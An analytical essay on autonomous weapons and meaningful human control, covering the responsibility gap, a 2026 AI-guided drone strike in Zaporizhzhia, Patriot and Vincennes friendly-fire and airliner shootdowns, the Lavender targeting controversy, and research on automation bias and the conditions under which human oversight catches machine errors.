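Suppose a weapon does kill the wrong people. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem that may follow the responsibility gap. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict, and it seems unfair to blame either of them for what they couldn't foresee. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces the idea from Matthias to Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, who applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Sparrow's argument, which *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical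 Infrastructure* (2025) summarises, goes roughly like this:

1. Killing in war is acceptable only if somebody can justly answer for it.
2. Nobody can justly answer for what they could neither predict nor control.
3. Programmers and commanders can neither predict nor control what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, and the weapon is not a moral agent, so it can't answer for itself.

Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers had warned that it might choose badly. The commander never ordered the attack, and punishing the aircraft would make no sense because it can't suffer.

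Politicians and religious leaders often stress accountability. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, told the UN Security Council that AI cannot "be held accountable", Asia Times reported. The Holy See took the same position on autonomous weapons in 2021, according to *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*.

One could object to Sparrow that nobody can hold a rifle accountable either, and that there are always designers and commanders to hold responsible for the machine. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues similarly that Sparrow's commander was free not to activate the weapon and could foresee that a machine acting by itself might make errors. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and blames any responsibility gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not on the technology.

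This objection is right that there is always somebody to question, but it is less convincing that there is always somebody to blame. Every officer knows that weapons sometimes fail. If that knowledge were enough for blame, anyone who ordered an air strike would be culpable whenever a well-maintained bomb had a faulty fin. To be blamed, an officer must have known something more specific, such as a reason to expect that this weapon would fail in this place.

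Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argues that existing international law likewise holds people criminally liable only if they acted intentionally or recklessly. A careful commander who used a well-tested weapon would therefore not be criminally liable. Crootof proposes making states liable for serious violations even when no individual is guilty, just as modern tort law developed to deal with the accidents of the Industrial Revolution.

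State liability would close only part of the gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap. Roughly, a culpability gap means no one is to blame, a moral accountability gap means no one can explain the decision to those it affected, a public accountability gap means no official answers to the public, and an active responsibility gap means no one feels obliged to prevent the harm. Compensation from a state could help with public accountability, but there would still be no one to blame.

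Human control may be most useful for active responsibility, the obligation to prevent harm before it happens. An officer who expects to answer personally for a drone's attacks has a strong reason to ask what else is in the area before releasing it. The philosopher John Danaher argues that responsibility gaps can sometimes be desirable because they relieve people of tragic choices, but an army might come to like that relief too much.

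Sparrow's demand that somebody answer for every killing is also stricter than the standard people apply to ordinary weapons. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a car through Kabul for hours and then killed ten civilians, seven of them children. People had made every decision, and the Pentagon punished none of them. Human control makes it possible to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't ensure that institutions will.

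### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The drone attack of 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, is a useful test because people and software each made part of the choice. The analyst Kateryna Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

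Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that no person steered the drone. It had no antenna for contacting an operator. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could examine the stored terrain images and code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

The code is the important evidence. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because it might be following a programmed route. Reporters saw the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, but the published account doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Nvidia identified its product from the photographs, but they couldn't show what software it was running. Most of the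 account therefore depends on officials and experts from a country at war with Russia. It is credible, partly because Ukraine had found similar drones before the attack, but outsiders can't fully check it.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the object it had selected, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

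| Decision or event | Who or what settled it | Likely part in the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a petrol station in a city | People | Sent an armed drone to a place where civilians were likely to be |
| Timing and warhead | People | Affected how many people were nearby and how far the blast reached |
| Picking an object at the station, probably propane tanks | Software | Perhaps set the final line of approach |
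| Flying the last stretch | Software | Took the drone into the wall |
| Carrying on with people below | Nobody | Left no chance to turn away |

Letting the software choose the target seems to have made very little difference. If an operator had marked the tanks on a screen and target lock had guided the drone the rest of the way, it might well have hit the same wall. A pilot with a live picture might have steered round the building, or seen the people and turned away. But the pilot would have been under orders to attack a petrol station, so we can't assume they would have spared the people there.

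There isn't much of a responsibility gap here either. The reports mention no military use of the station. If it had none, the attack was unlawful as soon as people chose the place, and whoever ordered it is responsible for the deaths even though the drone missed. Kramer reports that Russia had been aiming test drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations in the city, and at military recruitment centres.

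A gap in responsibility could open if the operators had instead sent the drone to an army fuel depot and its software had picked out a propane tank beside a family's house 300 metres away. The operators chose a lawful target and believed the drone would stay with it. The programmers trained the software to recognise fuel tanks and assumed nobody would use it near houses. Unless one of these groups had a specific warning, both would have a decent defence.

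Autonomous choice alone does not create a gap in responsibility. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Software had far more influence over who died there than in Zaporizhzhia, yet responsibility is easier to assign because the order covered everybody. If one of the soldiers had been trying to surrender, the fault would have been in the order. Responsibility is harder to assign when people give a careful order and the machine departs from it.

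### The freedom not to shoot

Some writers would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons always obeyed lawful orders. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, holds that human judgement is part of what makes a system of justice, and that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." Christof Heyns was concerned with killings that are lawful but awful. If an army sets its machines to use all the force the law allows, they will kill people whom a soldier might have spared.

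Shany and Shereshevsky develop this into an argument about choice. Their main example is a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't feel like it. The argument that they build on such cases has three premises:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to.
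2. The freedom to hold back matters to human dignity, both for the soldier who has it and for the enemy who can still hope to benefit from it.
3. A fully autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its instructions, so nobody has that freedom at the moment of attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that armies should not use autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, even if the weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do. They define this control narrowly, as a person's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the attack, so good design and a careful decision to deploy the weapon are not enough.

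They also give a more practical reason. Armies today attack only some of the people and things they lawfully could, but autonomous weapons might attack all of them, all the time. Many more soldiers could then die, even if no weapon ever hit a civilian by mistake. This seems the most persuasive part of the argument because it doesn't depend on a particular view of dignity.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that anyone who counts the lives soldiers' compassion saves must also count the civilians whom soldiers deliberately kill. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they are defending choice, not any particular emotion. This only partly answers Heller, because soldiers who are free to spare a running man are also free to massacre a village. A civilian has a better chance of mercy from angry soldiers than from a machine, but may also be in more danger from them.

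If killing without a chance of mercy violates dignity, so does much ordinary artillery fire, because a gunner who fires at map coordinates 20 km away never sees the people there. A commander can still decide not to fire, but this is as true of an autonomous drone as of artillery. The argument works best when the robot replaces someone who would have seen the target, which in Ukraine is often a drone pilot. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut pleaded by gesture with the crew of a Ukrainian drone, who dropped him a note and led him to their lines.

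Sparrow worries that nobody can predict what the weapon will do, while Shany and Shereshevsky worry that its victims' fate is fixed in advance. These worries are in some tension, but they can both be right, since an outcome may be one that nobody can predict or choose. For example, a target might survive because the drone's battery fails, without anyone having decided to show mercy.

Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that weapons that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build any. In a simple version, an army could forbid its drones to attack anyone who is unarmed or moving away from the front. But this restraint would come from a rule, and the people writing it would not have thought to include a detail like the trousers.

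The other limit is more important. They accept that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, this could outweigh the value of choice. Their argument sets a higher standard for such claims, but they don't specify how high.

### One fault across a fleet

Scharre bases his argument on how much damage a weapon can do when it fails, even if it works properly in most conditions, rather than on law or dignity. He compares such a failure to a runaway machine gun, which keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The gun's crew can break the ammunition belt or point the barrel somewhere safe (Common Dreams, 2021), but the user of a fully autonomous weapon may be unable to stop or redirect it.

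According to Scharre, the damage from an autonomous system's error depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the error goes uncorrected. A home thermostat can malfunction all day without hurting anyone, but a weapon may do terrible harm in minutes. If every weapon of that type has the same software, the fault may appear in all of them.

Suppose an army releases 100 drones that will reach their targets at a steady rate over an hour, but a recent update makes them mistake combine harvesters for armoured vehicles. If a person has to approve each attack, an alert operator will refuse the first one and raise the alarm. If nobody is watching and the first reports of burning harvesters take half an hour to arrive, about 50 drones will have attacked by then, and the other 50 will too unless somebody can still call them off.

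Soldiers also mistake harvesters for tanks, but they don't usually all do it at once. This makes average error rates a poor guide to the danger. Imagine that soldiers wrongly attack in 2% of cases, each independently of the others. The machines have a 1% chance per operation of a shared fault that makes all their attacks wrong, and are otherwise perfect. Over many operations of 100 attacks each:

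| | Average wrongful attacks per operation | Chance that all 100 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 2 | Practically zero |
| Machines | 1 | 1% |

A cautious government might prefer soldiers even to machines that do half as much harm on average. If the machines made a hundred mistaken attacks in an hour, they could wreck a friendly unit or, in a crisis, start a war.

A shared fault could come from a software error, hacking, an enemy who has learned to manipulate the weapons, or an unexpected interaction with the surroundings. Scharre draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Testing makes such accidents rarer, but they are inevitable over a long enough period.

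Uniform software also has an advantage. Engineers who find a fault can correct it in every drone overnight, while an army has to train each new recruit to avoid the same mistakes. This would reduce total errors over a long war, but it helps less on the first day, when engineers discover the fault only because it has killed people.

A better objection is that an army can contain the damage without having a person approve each attack. It can release drones in small batches, limit their time in the air, or run different software in different units. Scharre's argument is compatible with all of these, since people would be deciding in advance how much a failure could destroy. His argument supports having a reliable way to stop a fault before it spreads. Human approval of each attack is one such way, if the approver notices that something is wrong.

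### If machines make fewer mistakes

The same objection applies to all four arguments. If machines harmed fewer civilians than soldiers do, more civilians would die under a rule that keeps people in control.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made this case in detail in 2009. He started from how badly people behave in war. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten reported mistreating civilians.

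Arkin thought that robots could do better than human soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. It has no anger or wish for revenge. People under stress tend to ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect to see, and a robot need not do this. It could also combine information from many sensors quickly, and report crimes by the soldiers around it. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would compare each planned attack with coded rules of war and block any that broke them.

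Arkin argued that robots might behave better than human soldiers, not that they would be perfect. In 2015 he argued that a ban was premature. Others have made stronger claims. The Jerusalem Post published a version of this argument in which an autonomous weapon "would not harm innocents", which no weapon could guarantee. Shany and Shereshevsky cite scholars who think the law might even require armies to use autonomous weapons if those weapons caused less suffering.

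The United States made a related claim in a 2018 paper for the CCW's expert group. It listed five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

- Munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves when they are no longer needed.
- Software could make commanders more aware of civilians nearby.
- It could improve estimates of what an attack would do.
- Machines could identify, select and engage targets more accurately.
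- Robots could reduce the need to fire back immediately in self-defence.

Only the fourth clearly depends on a machine choosing what to attack. A shell that deactivates itself, or a program that warns of a school beside the target, leaves that choice with a person. The American list is therefore a good argument for more autonomy in weapons, but most of it is compatible with human control of their critical functions.

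### What evidence there is

No public study compares the civilian harm that autonomous weapons and similar human-controlled weapons cause in combat. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) report proponents' argument that autonomous systems promise better accuracy and better compliance with the law. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats a reduction in war crimes as a possibility. *Programmed to Obey* accepts for the sake of argument that the machines could outperform people.

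There is indirect evidence that technology can help. According to AFCEA, an American defence association, the ICRC has accepted that greater precision may reduce harm to civilians. But a precise weapon can still destroy the wrong house if someone aims it there. Waymo's safety record shows that software, with some remote help, can outperform people at a dangerous task, but its cars don't face an enemy trying to fool them.

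Whether an autonomous weapon would make civilians safer also depends on what it replaces. Kramer reports an argument that future weapons should be required to have AI, because a shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. A drone that searches for a tank, and does not attack if it finds a school bus, could easily be safer for civilians than artillery fire on the same village. But it might be less safe than a drone whose pilot can also see the bus.

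Arkin's case assumes an army that wants to obey the law, a weakness that better sensors won't fix. An ethical governor enforces the rules its owner writes. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on civilians, and a commander planning a massacre has to worry that they will refuse, but a robot would refuse only if somebody had programmed it to. The drone in Zaporizhzhia apparently looked for the kind of object people had trained it to attack, which was a propane tank at a petrol station.

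Robots may also hold their fire less often than Arkin hoped. An army can let a cheap drone wait and risk being destroyed, but it may not want to lose an expensive drone that way, or lose a tank because a drone waited too long to fire. Commanders in a desperate war will feel pressure to change the setting that makes a robot hold its fire when the target is in doubt.

### Why test results may not carry over to war

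Good results on a test range can mislead even when the testers are honest, partly because military vehicles are usually much more common in a test than on a real road.

A hypothetical drone correctly attacks 95% of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly attacks 2% of the civilian ones. The table shows what happens when it sees 1,000 vehicles, depending on how many are military.

| Military vehicles | Attacks on military vehicles | Attacks on civilian vehicles | Civilian share of attacks |
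|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (test range) | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 20 (busy road behind the front) | 19 | 20 | 51% |

The drone's error rates are the same in every row, but about one attack in fifty is wrong on the test range and more than half are wrong on the busy road. A person with the same error rates would do just as badly, but may have information the drone lacks, for example that the road is an evacuation route.

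Rare errors also take many trials to rule out. If a weapon makes no errors in a series of independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. After 300 attacks without an error, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that it is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without an error, in conditions like those of the war.

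Enemies can also adapt to deceive the drones. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. They are trying to protect civilians, but soldiers could use the same method to make a missile launcher look like a farm shed. The drones might then miss the launcher, or their programmers might loosen the target profile until it included real sheds. In war, someone is always trying to push automated systems outside normal conditions, and Scharre calls these systems "brittle" because they can perform better than people in normal conditions but fail badly outside them.

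None of this proves that soldiers are safer. Armies rarely publish error rates for human decisions either, and those decisions also get worse under fire. But supporters of the challenge need a machine that does better than people in the same places, not just in a test, against an enemy who has had time to study it, and without rare failures so large that they wipe out the gain.

A third option, besides leaving the decision to a person or to a machine, is to let either of them stop an attack. On the busy road in the example, the drone would propose 39 attacks, 20 of them on civilian vehicles. Suppose an operator with a clear picture refuses 16 of those 20, but also wrongly refuses two of the 19 attacks on military vehicles. That leaves 17 correct attacks and four wrong ones, which is much better than the drone did alone. If the operator is tired or trusts the drone too much, and refuses only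 one of the 20, the drone still destroys 19 civilian vehicles.

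## How well people in control prevent errors

Human approval makes a weapon safer only if the operator catches its mistakes, and nobody seems to have published figures on how often real weapon crews do. The most detailed evidence comes from inquiries into disasters, which show why people missed an error. They leave out the errors that people caught, so they can't be used to estimate how often human control works. In experiments, researchers can count how many errors people catch, but the participants are usually volunteers with little at stake.

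### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

The American Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. He thought the mode unsuitable for Patriot. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where few people would have worried about a stray shot, but Patriot fires into lower airspace that friendly aircraft also use.

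During the invasion of Iraq, on the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which established this sequence:

1. The Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait, at about 18,000 feet.
2. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, not on the threat from Iraq, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
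3. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. The battery sent an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its own crew didn't know about, and no answer came.
5. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died.

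The crew broke no rules. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had taught them about generic threats rather than how to recognise a false alarm. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

They also had almost nothing to check the screen against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air traffic. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The lack of a reply to the encrypted form was weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed, because that form had performed badly in many exercises, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel.

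The American investigation blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's faulty transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The British account seems better because transponders do fail, and a crew is there to notice when the other evidence doesn't fit.

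### A second look that fired the missile

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a human check. Units left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone switched it to "ready".

Hawley describes a failure later in the invasion, when radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries' computers were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

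A human decided to use force here only in the sense that a person gave an order and a missile was launched. The director understood the order to mean "prepare," but the computer executed it as a command to fire. A human check works only if the person knows what the machine will do in response.

Patriot was otherwise very good at its main job. The Defense Science Board found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. But two of the 11 targets that American crews fired at were friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Crews shot down only one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 sorties, but these mistakes still made up nearly a fifth of their engagements.

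This meant that the crews went for very long periods with nothing wrong, then had to spot an exception within a minute. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He worried about his operators' "absolute trust in automation".

That trust is a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Hawley traces it to decisions others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training never covered this. The Army drilled its crews in routines, put inexperienced people in important positions and took Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War as proof that the system worked. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly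 fire problems* (2003), officers had also become less skilled at following other air traffic because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Hawley had warned of most of these problems in an unpublished paper in 1992.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley, who had once been more optimistic, thinks this is a lot to expect of them, because people are very bad at watching a machine that is almost always right. The Army changed its training after 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

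### The Vincennes and the airliner that was climbing

The opposite error happened in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by fighter jets, and headed towards the ship. About seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14, and the missiles killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

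The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that recorded what its sensors measured. For the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), specialists compared these recordings with the crew's accounts.

| | Recorded by the ship's computers | Reported by the ship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Over 12,000 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
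| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A general code that any aircraft can send | A military code that the crew linked to F-14s |

The mistake about the signal came early. An operator selected the aircraft on his display as it left the airport, but the device that read identification signals stayed pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested it might be an airliner, but nobody else disputed the identification.

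In the last half-minute or so, a petty officer began reporting over the ship's internal network that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The investigators thought he might have read out the range, which was falling, instead of the height. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress who is certain of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence trusted his colleagues and passed the reports on as fact without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown they were wrong.

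Rogers had known about the aircraft for 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that equipment fell over in the control room. He still turned down a request to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because it was giving off no radar signals.

US Department of Defense investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false height mattered. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was close enough to attack from its true height and hadn't answered any warnings. Both were American officers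 judging an American crew, and Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, so their views on blame deserve some caution. The recordings are better evidence, since they contradict the crew's story.

Aegis could measure an aircraft's height and speed but could not identify its type. Standing instructions in the Gulf also labelled every track that came from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A fully automatic ship with perfect measurements and a rule like that might also have fired on the airliner, perhaps sooner.

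Another crew did better with much the same information. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat to his ship, partly because it gave off no radar signals and wouldn't pass close by. An observer remembered people in the Sides control room shouting about a commercial aircraft. But the Sides was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it, so its captain had an easier decision.

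These cases suggest that general advice about trusting machines is of little use, because the Patriot crew in Kuwait should have trusted its screen less, while the crew of the Vincennes should have looked at its screens more, and neither knew in advance which situation it was in. Crowe suggested redesigning the display so that the large screen in front of the captain showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Better displays have not ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own jets over the Red Sea, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many separate problems, some of them systemic.

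### Software that recommends targets

Some military software proposes targets but cannot attack them. A person decides on each strike and other people carry it out, so the software is not an autonomous weapon. It is still a good test of human control because, formally, every attack has a human in the loop.

The best-known example is Lavender, which Israel's military has reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham revealed it in +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the program's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source typically spent about 20 seconds checking only that each target was male before authorising a bombing, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). Officers did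 this even though they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The same source felt that he had "zero added value as a human", Common Dreams reported.

If that account is right, the check could catch very few errors. Checking people's sex removes any women from the program's list, but men with no real link to a militant group stay on it, including any the program has confused with someone else.

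The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this description. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the officers are anonymous and Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem, because the military mostly described its rules, while the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. A directive that requires an independent examination offers little protection if officers have 20 seconds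 to carry it out.

A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children in 2026, during the American and Israeli war on Iran. Palantir's Maven software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during that war. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much each cause contributed.

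If old intelligence was the main cause, blaming the software may be a mistake. A person who checks a proposed target against the same outdated file will find no discrepancy, however long they take. The reported warnings would matter more, because they suggest somebody had better information but could not stop the strike.

### Experiments on automation bias

In experiments, researchers can count errors under controlled conditions. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets later did.

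In a survey of the public, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course that teaches operators what a system can do, without showing them how it fails, might therefore make automation bias worse. Patriot crews had roughly this kind of training before 2003, although the survey can't prove that it had the same effect on them.

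The cadets rarely followed wrong AI advice, but everyone who did this task had seen the aircraft for themselves and committed to an answer before receiving any advice. The crew in Kuwait saw a symbol that already showed the computer's classification. The experiment therefore measures how people treat advice when they have their own evidence, which is the easier case. Sele and Chugunova also found that people who can intervene don't always do so when it matters most.

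### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

How a machine shares control may matter as much as whether it shares it at all. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The car kept to 50 km/h and steered itself past slower traffic on a two-way road. Once in every automated drive, it steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit them if the driver had done nothing.

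Each driver tried two arrangements, four times each:

- **Shared control.** The driver and the automation both turn the wheel all the time, and each can feel the other's force.
- **Traded control.** The automation steers alone until the driver applies enough force, and then it lets go completely. It takes over again once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

Drivers reacted faster under shared control by 1.33 standard deviations, a very large difference. Some of it may come from the measurement, because the researchers detected drivers' reactions differently in each arrangement. They measured the time left before a collision the same way in both, and on that measure the advantage was only 0.35 standard deviations. Shared control probably helps, but by less than the reaction times suggest.

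Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that a late reaction requires a bigger turn of the wheel, which feels more like doing something. Complacency is another possible explanation, but it should have made drivers slower under the arrangement that gave them a greater sense of control, and they were faster. Armies may therefore learn little about how much control their operators have by asking them how much they feel.

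George and colleagues call their results preliminary because the drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community. A bigger problem with applying the results to weapons is that the car failed in every automated drive and the researchers had told the drivers to expect mistakes, so nobody had to stay alert through thousands of uneventful hours. Still, a driver who always applies some force to the wheel never has to take over after doing nothing, which is when Patriot crews were weakest. Designers can't copy this for a weapon that needs one decision in an hour, but they might keep operators busy with other parts of the job, such as tracking all the aircraft nearby.

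### When control works

To catch a machine's errors in these cases, people need enough time, information that doesn't come from the machine, a manageable workload and real authority to refuse.

| Case | Time | Independent information | Workload | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | About a minute | Almost none | Long quiet, then an alarm | Yes, but training favoured firing |
| F/A-18 | Short | Little, and the track was false | Sudden pressure | Yes, but the order to prepare fired the missile |
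| Vincennes | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Correct data that key officers didn't check | Very heavy | Yes |
| Lavender, as its critics describe it | About 20 seconds | Available, but not required | A long list of names | On paper |

People need time to catch an error, but more time doesn't help if they have no information to check. The crew of the Vincennes had nearly four times as long as the crew in Kuwait and still made the wrong decision. Sometimes no arrangement can provide enough time. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force allowed the batteries to fire only with its specific permission. This moved the decision to people who could see more of the sky, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask first. Hawley says the rule took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

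Independent information seems to be the condition that armies most easily overlook. When several people rely on one source, their agreement may add nothing. Three others on the Vincennes supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators couldn't establish that they had reached that belief independently. A second opinion is most useful when it is based on another sensor or comes from a person who hasn't yet heard the first.

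Workload can be too high, as it was for Rogers, or too low, as it usually was for Patriot crews. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each name in a target list can get through 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. If a serious check takes ten minutes, the same analyst gets through 48, and the army needs 30 analysts to finish the same list in one shift.

Operators with the authority to refuse to fire also need permission to be wrong. An officer who doesn't fire at a real missile may lose the whole battery, while one who follows the existing rules and fires at a friendly aircraft may face no penalty, as in Kuwait. An army that wants operators to question the machine has to make questioning it a normal part of the job. Hawley points to air traffic control and aircraft carrier decks, where people stay wary even when everything seems to be working. Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003, and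 in 2017 Hawley thought they still didn't.

All four conditions also depend on the operators' skill. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto" fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. Hawley wants crews to practise on hard cases that show when the system deserves trust. Skilled crews won't always intervene more. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, operators who insist on judging every shot can be overwhelmed, and the defence then fails because they trust the automation too little.

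### Who takes the blame

If these conditions are missing, a person can be in charge of a machine with little influence over it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator with little real control can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the organisations behind it. This is the reverse of a responsibility gap, because the wrong person is blamed rather than no one.

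The F/A-18 case fits Elish's description well. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold "these young men responsible".

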